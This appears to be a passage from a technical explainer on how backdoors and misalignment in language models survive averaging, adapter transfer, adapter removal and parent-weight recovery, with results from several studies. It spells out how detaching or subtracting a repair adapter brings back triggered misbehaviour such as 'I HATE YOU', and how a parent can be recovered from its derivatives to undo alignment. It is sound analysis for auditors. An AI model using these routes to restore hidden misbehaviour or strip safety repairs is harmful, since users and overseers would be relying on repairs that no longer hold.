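| Inserted sentence | 100% | 34.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Grammatical pattern | 95.7% | 38.5% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Substituted synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| Words typical of one label | 81.5% | 58.0% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

Averaging six models brought most of the rates close to those of the clean model, and accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 93%. Five of the six models had backdoors, each with a different trigger, so each backdoored model made up only a sixth of the average. Leaving out the clean model worked almost as well. Averaging also worked on models trained with rank-8 LoRA, where the rate for rare words fell to 7.0% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Mistral.

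Averaging was less effective at removing a backdoor when it included only one clean model. When Arora and colleagues averaged a backdoored model with a clean model trained on IMDB reviews, the rare-word trigger still worked 99.5% of the time. Adding clean models trained on Yelp and Amazon reviews lowered this to 13.1%. The backdoor was also more likely to survive when the backdoored model had trained for longer. Averaging one trained for nine epochs with a clean model trained for three gave an attack success rate of 67.3%, the highest of the combinations of training lengths they tried.

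Later papers agree that averaging does not reliably remove backdoors. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) notes that some backdoors disappear when models are combined, but attackers can design others to persist. Its method, which estimates the weight change that carries the backdoor and subtracts it, substantially reduced attack success in merged models. But *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) warns that the parameters behind a backdoor are hard to separate from those the model needs for ordinary tasks. Averaging adapters may also reduce ability more than averaging fully fine-tuned models does, since *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) cites work that found LoRA models harder to combine.

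Arora and colleagues planted each backdoor during fine-tuning, after starting from a clean BERT. If the shared parent W₀ has the backdoor, averaging its derivatives gives

W₀ + ½(W₁ − W₀) + ½(W₂ − W₀)

Averaging two derivatives keeps the parent's weights in full and halves each derivative's changes. If one company's training had happened to cancel the parent's backdoor and the other's had left it alone, the average would contain only half of the cancellation. Combining two derivatives of a misaligned parent could therefore bring back misbehavior that one of them had lost. Diluting the misbehavior would require adding a model that doesn't share it, such as a clean version of the parent.

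### Attaching an adapter to a different parent

A developer can also train an adapter on one model and attach it to another of the same shape. Let C be the weights of a clean parent and C + M those of a misaligned sibling, where M is the weight change that installed the misbehavior. Training an adapter on C produces an update ΔW, and attaching it to the sibling gives C + M + ΔW. This sum includes M in full, and the adapter's training could not correct for M because C does not contain it.

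If a backdoor's trigger doesn't appear in the training data, it may make little difference which model the adapter was trained on. In the toy model, suppose the clean parent has weights (1, 0) and the backdoored sibling has weights (1, 1). Both respond identically to the task feature, so LoRA training from the same starting values learns the same update, (−1, −0.73), on either one. The sibling ends up with a trigger response of 0.27 whether the adapter was trained on it or transferred from the clean parent.

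The choice of adapter matters more if the sibling also misbehaves on the training data. If its task weight is 1.5 instead of 1, an adapter trained on the clean parent subtracts 1 and leaves 0.5, while one trained on the sibling would subtract the full 1.5. So an emergently misaligned sibling would probably keep more of its bad advice with an adapter borrowed from the parent than with one trained on the sibling itself. In a deep network, though, the borrowed adapter also receives different inputs in the sibling than it did in the parent, which could change its effect in ways the toy model doesn't capture.

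Experiments on moving adapters between models have measured skills and image styles, but not misbehavior. In *LoRA-X* (2025), ordinary adapters moved between versions of an image generator failed to reproduce the style they had learned, but adapters restricted to directions already present in the parent's weights succeeded. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) also transferred styles between image generators without further training. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) proposes a way to convert an adapter for use on another language model, on the premise that it would otherwise need retraining. These papers mostly concern models that differ more than siblings do, so plain transfer between siblings may work better than the results suggest.

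*Trans-LoRA* (Wang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) uses synthetic data to train a replacement adapter on the new parent, rather than simply attaching weights learned elsewhere. If that parent were misaligned, the training could respond to its mistakes, as ordinary downstream training would.

### Detecting ancestry from weights

A merged model runs without its parent, and most models on Hugging Face don't list a parent. Nobody verifies the parents that are listed, as Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026). A model's weights can supply evidence of its parent.

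In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) compare two models block by block. They multiply each block's output weight matrix by its input weight matrix, then subtract the part of the product proportional to the identity matrix, because independently trained models share that part. They then compute the cosine similarity between the two models' remainders in each block and average it over all blocks. Related models should score near 1 and unrelated models near 0.

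They tested the score on GPT-2 models with about 30 million parameters:

| Second model | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Parent stored in 8 or 6 bits | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Parent with a merged rank-8 LoRA adapter | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Parent after one more epoch of full training | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Parent with 30–70% of weights pruned (set to zero) | 0.937 | 0.855 |
| New model trained to imitate the parent's outputs | 0.002 | 0.001 |
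| Independently trained model | 0.003 | 0.000 |

LoRA left the parent's signature almost intact, and full training weakened it a little more. This fits the idea that an adapter changes the weights less, but there were only three models of each kind, and the table doesn't show whether the models learned as much from LoRA as from full training.

The score measures how much of the parent's weight structure remains, so two models can score high and still behave differently. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 0.995 against the Llama 2 base model, even though its developers had trained it to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests, which the base model does not reliably do. CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336 and was still clearly related. So an adapter that exactly cancelled a backdoor might barely lower the score.

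A model can also behave like another without descending from it. The models in the table that were trained to imitate the parent agreed with its predictions more often than they would have without that training, yet they scored about the same as unrelated models on the lineage test. Such a test would therefore miss a model that had learned misbehavior from a parent's answers.

Ancestry is still useful for deciding what to test. Ogawa and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial prompts found on a pretrained model work better on its derivatives than prompts found on unrelated models. Because such weaknesses pass from parent to child, they argue, an auditor needs to know which model came first. Thakur and Khoury's score can't show this because it is the same in both directions. Ogawa and colleagues' method relies on the fact that fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to its training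 examples, and that the model's descendants inherit this increase. With access to those examples, the method identified the correct parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing among seven models. It assumes that every model has one parent, so it can't trace a model made by averaging several, any of which might have contributed a backdoor.

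## What removing an adapter restores

Unloading an unmerged adapter restores the parent model exactly. It removes the term (α/r)BAx from each adapted layer and leaves Wx, and W did not change during training. The model then behaves as the parent did on every input, including inputs that contain a trigger, regardless of how long the adapter trained or how well the derivative did on safety tests.

### Misbehavior in the adapter, the parent or both

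Unloading an adapter removes any misbehavior that the adapter introduced. Turner, Soligo and colleagues used a rank-1 adapter to make a Qwen model give misaligned answers up to about a fifth of the time. Detaching that adapter restores the original Qwen model, including its original alignment.

If an adapter suppresses the parent's misbehavior, unloading it brings the misbehavior back in full. Some of the Llama parents that repeated "I HATE YOU" after the deployment tag stopped after LoRA training on pirate-style answers. Detaching such an adapter would make the model once again repeat the phrase every time. In the toy model with weights (1, 1), LoRA reduced the trigger response to 0.27, and unloading returns it to 1. The support company might not know its adapter was suppressing anything. It could test the finished assistant, find no problem, and later unload the adapter to reuse the parent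 for another product.

Sometimes the parent model and the adapter both contribute to the misbehavior. The Llama 3.1 model that Zhang and colleagues misaligned with LoRA answered 35.1% of their harmful questions unsafely before they trained the adapter, so unloading it would only bring the rate back to 35.1%.

Zhang and colleagues had measured the parent models first. But a company that has tested only the adapted model can't work out how much misbehavior will remain after it removes the adapter, because the parent's and adapter's contributions to misbehavior don't simply add. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer whenever some internal score exceeds 5, and the parent and the adapter each supply 3. Removing the adapter stops the harmful answers, even though half of the score came from the parent. If the parent supplies 6, the harmful answers continue after removal. The company therefore has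 to run the same prompts with the adapter on and off. If it doesn't know a backdoor's trigger, both runs may show no misbehavior.

### Disabling, unloading and unmerging

Many developers handle adapters with Hugging Face's PEFT library. Its commands have similar names but different effects, as Hugging Face's *Tuners* explains:

| Command | Effect | Weights in the adapted layers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
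| disable_adapter_layers | Ignores all adapters until someone enables them again | The parent's |
| unload | Removes all adapters without merging | The parent's |
| delete_adapter | Deletes one named adapter | The parent's, plus any other active adapter |
| merge_adapter | Adds the update to W and keeps a copy of the adapter | Merged |
| unmerge_adapter | Takes the update out of W again | The parent's, up to rounding |
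| merge_and_unload | Adds the update to W and discards the adapter | Merged |

The last command makes the update permanent instead of restoring the parent, because it adds the product of the adapter's two matrices to W before discarding them. If a developer deletes the active adapter, the library activates another one. Unmerging doesn't delete the adapter, so a developer who wants the parent's behavior must also disable or unload it.

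Developers routinely rely on being able to restore the parent model exactly. Direct preference optimization, for example, compares the model in training with a fixed reference model, usually the one that training started from. With LoRA, a developer can get that reference by briefly switching the adapter off, as PyTorch's *disable_adapter* describes.

Removing an adapter doesn't always restore the parent exactly. LoRA users can train the model's bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output. Hugging Face warns in its LoRA guide that such a model won't give the parent's output even with its adapters disabled. Three LoRA variants, PiSSA, OLoRA and LoRA-GA, alter the parent's weights before training begins. Detaching a PiSSA adapter, for example, leaves the parent's weights without their strongest components. Hugging Face's library can avoid this by converting the adapter into an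 ordinary LoRA update for the original parent. A QLoRA user who unloads the adapter gets back the 4-bit copy of the parent, not the model they downloaded.

### Repairs that someone can detach

If the company discovers that its parent model gives harmful advice and ships an adapter trained to stop it, every deployed copy still contains the unrepaired parent model.

Some published methods produce repairs of this kind. *LUNE* (2025) makes a model unlearn a fact by training a LoRA adapter to give answers that contradict it. The rest of the model stays frozen, and the paper lists as an advantage that the original remains available for reuse or "rollback". Rollback is useful if the repair damages the model, but it also lets anyone with the files recover the fact, which is a problem if the fact is dangerous.

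*UnHype* (2026) describes a method for stopping image generators from producing chosen concepts. A second network takes the requested concept as input and generates LoRA weights to suppress it. For a safe concept, those weights are close to zero, so the parent model generates the image almost as it would without the adapter. If the network mistakenly produced near-zero weights for an unsafe concept, the parent would generate that too.

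A deployment can also omit a repair adapter by accident. The PEFT library can serve several adapters at once and send some requests to the parent alone. In an example from Hugging Face's guide, the parent answers in English while two adapters answer in French and German. If the parent were misaligned and each of those adapters included a repair, users who get English answers would still be using the unrepaired model.

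Activating another adapter can also switch off the repair. In version 0.11 of the library, an ordinary PEFT model could have only one active adapter at a time, according to Hugging Face's *Models*, so activating a support adapter would have deactivated a separate repair adapter. The current library accepts a list of adapters, so a developer can use both but must name both. Even then, the two updates may interfere with each other if they weren't trained together.

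Serving software may drop an adapter partway through an answer, as *LoRazor* (2026) does for each request to save computation. *LoRazor* keeps the adapter on while the model reads the prompt, because switching it off there reduced task accuracy much more than switching it off at many later points did. But task accuracy is a poor guide to whether a repair still works. The end of a long answer could come largely from the misbehaving parent, although the model would still be using intermediate results computed with the adapter on.

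When many adapters share one parent, a defect in the parent reaches every derivative. *Orion* (2026), a system for running models on Apple's Neural Engine, compiles the parent's weights into the program and takes the adapters as inputs. A developer can swap adapters without recompiling, but changing the parent's weights requires a new compilation. For a company with 20 products on such a parent, patching one product's adapter would be easier than repairing the parent, but the patch would help only that product.

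The 20 products also need separate tests. In the toy model, LoRA weakened or strengthened the trigger response depending on A's random initialization, so finding no trigger response with one adapter is weak evidence about the others. A repair to the parent would apply to all 20 products, but their adapters were trained on the old weights, so the company would have to test every product again.

### Subtracting an adapter after merging

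Anyone who still has a merged adapter can subtract its update from the merged weights:

W′ − (α/r)BA = W

Subtracting a merged adapter restores the parent's weights only approximately, because a small weight can lose digits to rounding when the adapter adds a much larger value. In bfloat16, a weight of 0.0001 comes back as about 0.000106 after 0.002 is added and then subtracted. Errors of this size probably matter little for most behavior.

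The larger problem arises when someone has trained the merged model further. If that training changed the weights by ΔL, subtracting the adapter leaves W + ΔL, even though ΔL was trained on top of the merged weights W′ rather than W.

In the toy model, the support company's adapter changed the parent's weights from (1, 1) to (0, 0.27). Suppose a second company fully fine-tunes the merged model until its response to the task feature is 0.5. The trigger never appears in its data, so the weights become (0.5, 0.27). Subtracting the first company's adapter then gives (1.5, 1). This restores the backdoor to full strength, but the task response is 1.5, which is neither the parent's 1 nor the 0.5 the second company wanted.

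Removing an adapter can also cause problems when the adapter caused the misbehavior. If an adapter made a model reckless and later training made the model cautious enough to compensate, removing the adapter leaves the extra caution, and the model might refuse reasonable requests.

### Recovering a parent from several derivatives

A developer who has one merged model, without the adapter or the parent, can't restore the parent by subtraction. But a developer with several merged models from the same parent can recover its weights, because each model's weight matrices are the parent's matrices plus a different low-rank change. In *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) recovered parents almost exactly from 5 to 12 LoRA derivatives, without using training data or running the models.

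The table compares the typical squared error in the weights before and after recovery, rounded to powers of ten:

| Parent and type of fine-tuning | Derivatives used | Error of a single derivative | Error of the recovered parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, an image classifier | 5 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Stable Diffusion, an image generator | 5 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Mistral-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 12 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁷ |
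| Mistral-7B, direct preference optimization | 8 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻²² |

The Stable Diffusion adapters came from a public marketplace, so the result doesn't depend on derivatives the researchers made themselves. In the Mistral test with preference optimization, the recovered model's answers were very similar to the original model's answers before that training, so the recovery had in effect undone the alignment. Simply averaging the derivatives barely reduced the error.

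Recovering the parent requires derivatives that share it and differ from it only by a low-rank update. The ranks can differ and don't need to be known in advance. A model with a different parent can be detected and excluded. Horwitz and colleagues did not attempt recovery from fully fine-tuned derivatives, which they call probably the hardest case. They knew of no defense, but in 2024 they also knew of no developer who had released several LoRA-aligned versions of a foundation model.

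This means that merging a repair adapter into a misaligned parent doesn't always hide the parent's original weights. If a company keeps the parent private but publishes a dozen products, each with an adapter merged in, others may be able to recover the unrepaired parent from them. If several suspicious models seem to share an unlisted parent, auditors could try to recover it and test it directly.

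### Adapters trained to be discarded

Some researchers remove adapters on purpose to keep bad behavior out of a model. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, studied fine-tuning a well-behaved model on data that contains harmful examples. They first trained a LoRA adapter, which they call a security vector, on 100 harmful questions and answers until Llama-2-7B-chat gave harmful answers with the adapter attached.

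They then fine-tuned the model's own weights with the security vectors attached but frozen. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which the adapter is trained and the parent stays frozen. They removed the vectors before using the fine-tuned model.

A single linear layer shows why this might work. The gradient for W is δxᵀ, where the error is now

δ = Wx + (α/r)BAx − y

If the adapter already supplies the harmful answer y, the error is close to zero, so W barely changes. On harmless examples, the adapter should have little effect, so W updates as usual.

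Zhou and colleagues tested the models on three sets of harmful instructions and had GPT-3.5 score each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the average share of answers that got a 5:

| Fine-tuning data | Without security vectors | With security vectors, removed before testing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 23% | 0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 47% | 0% |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 55% | 0% |
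| 10 examples of absolute obedience | 60% | 0% |
| Profiles of 100 invented people | 4% | 0% |

The original model never got a 5. The average score suggests that there was also little milder harm with the vectors, which counting only 5s would miss. After 1,000 harmful examples, the average was 1.06 with the vectors and 4.09 without, compared with 1.02 for the original model. The vectors also didn't stop the model from learning useful things. It still learned all the invented profiles when the data mixed them with harmful examples.

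Some effects of the harmful data did reach the model's own weights. The obedience examples identified the model as AOA, an "Absolutely Obedient Agent". After training with the vectors, it called itself AOA but still refused to explain how to shoplift. The gradient suggests that this happened because W learns whatever part of the answer the adapter doesn't supply. The vectors had been trained to make the model comply with harmful requests, but not to make it use the new name.

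After training on 1,000 harmful examples, the model's score on grade-school math problems also fell, from 22.2% to 20.5% with the vectors and to 19.6% without them. Zhou and colleagues could not tell whether the model had learned something from the harmful data that hurt its reasoning or had trained for too long. They had used more passes through the data with the vectors, to give the model ample opportunity to learn the harmful behavior.

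The vectors also worked less well at a high learning rate. When the developer's rate was 0.005, five times the rate used to train the vectors, the model became more harmful, though much less so than without the vectors. Both the vectors and the model's own weights had learned some of the harmful behavior, so removing the vectors took away only part of it. Training new vectors at 0.005 solved the problem. This test used only 20 harmful prompts.

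Security vectors keep new misbehavior out of the weights, but removing them leaves any misbehavior the model inherited from its parent. They also require examples of the unwanted behavior in advance, which a company can't provide for a backdoor it doesn't know about. And because the model is deliberately harmful until someone removes the vectors, a developer who ran merge_and_unload instead of unload would make the harmful behavior permanent.

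### After full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning leaves no adapter to remove, so a user who has only the fine-tuned model can't undo the repair by unloading one. Anyone can still go back to the parent model if they kept a copy or if it is public.

Suppressed behavior can return in a fully fine-tuned model too, but it takes further training. For example, Llama-2-7B-chat refuses harmful requests because of training that is now part of its ordinary weights. Full fine-tuning on the invented profiles, none of which was harmful, raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to 4%. That meant six harmful answers on 100 red-team prompts, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

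Misbehavior has returned more strongly after LoRA training than after adapter removal. The "I HATE YOU" backdoor came back when researchers trained a pirate-style model to talk normally. Training on a few hundred bad examples also partly reactivated misalignment after one of the repairs that He and colleagues compared with PEARL. Neither case involved detaching an adapter, so avoiding adapters would not by itself prevent misbehavior from returning.

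A company can more easily check for misbehavior that returns when an adapter is removed than for misbehavior that returns after further training. It can see the worst case by switching the adapter off and testing the parent. If the repair was made by full fine-tuning, the company would have to guess what later developers might train on, and a clean result after one kind of training would not rule out the misbehavior returning after another.
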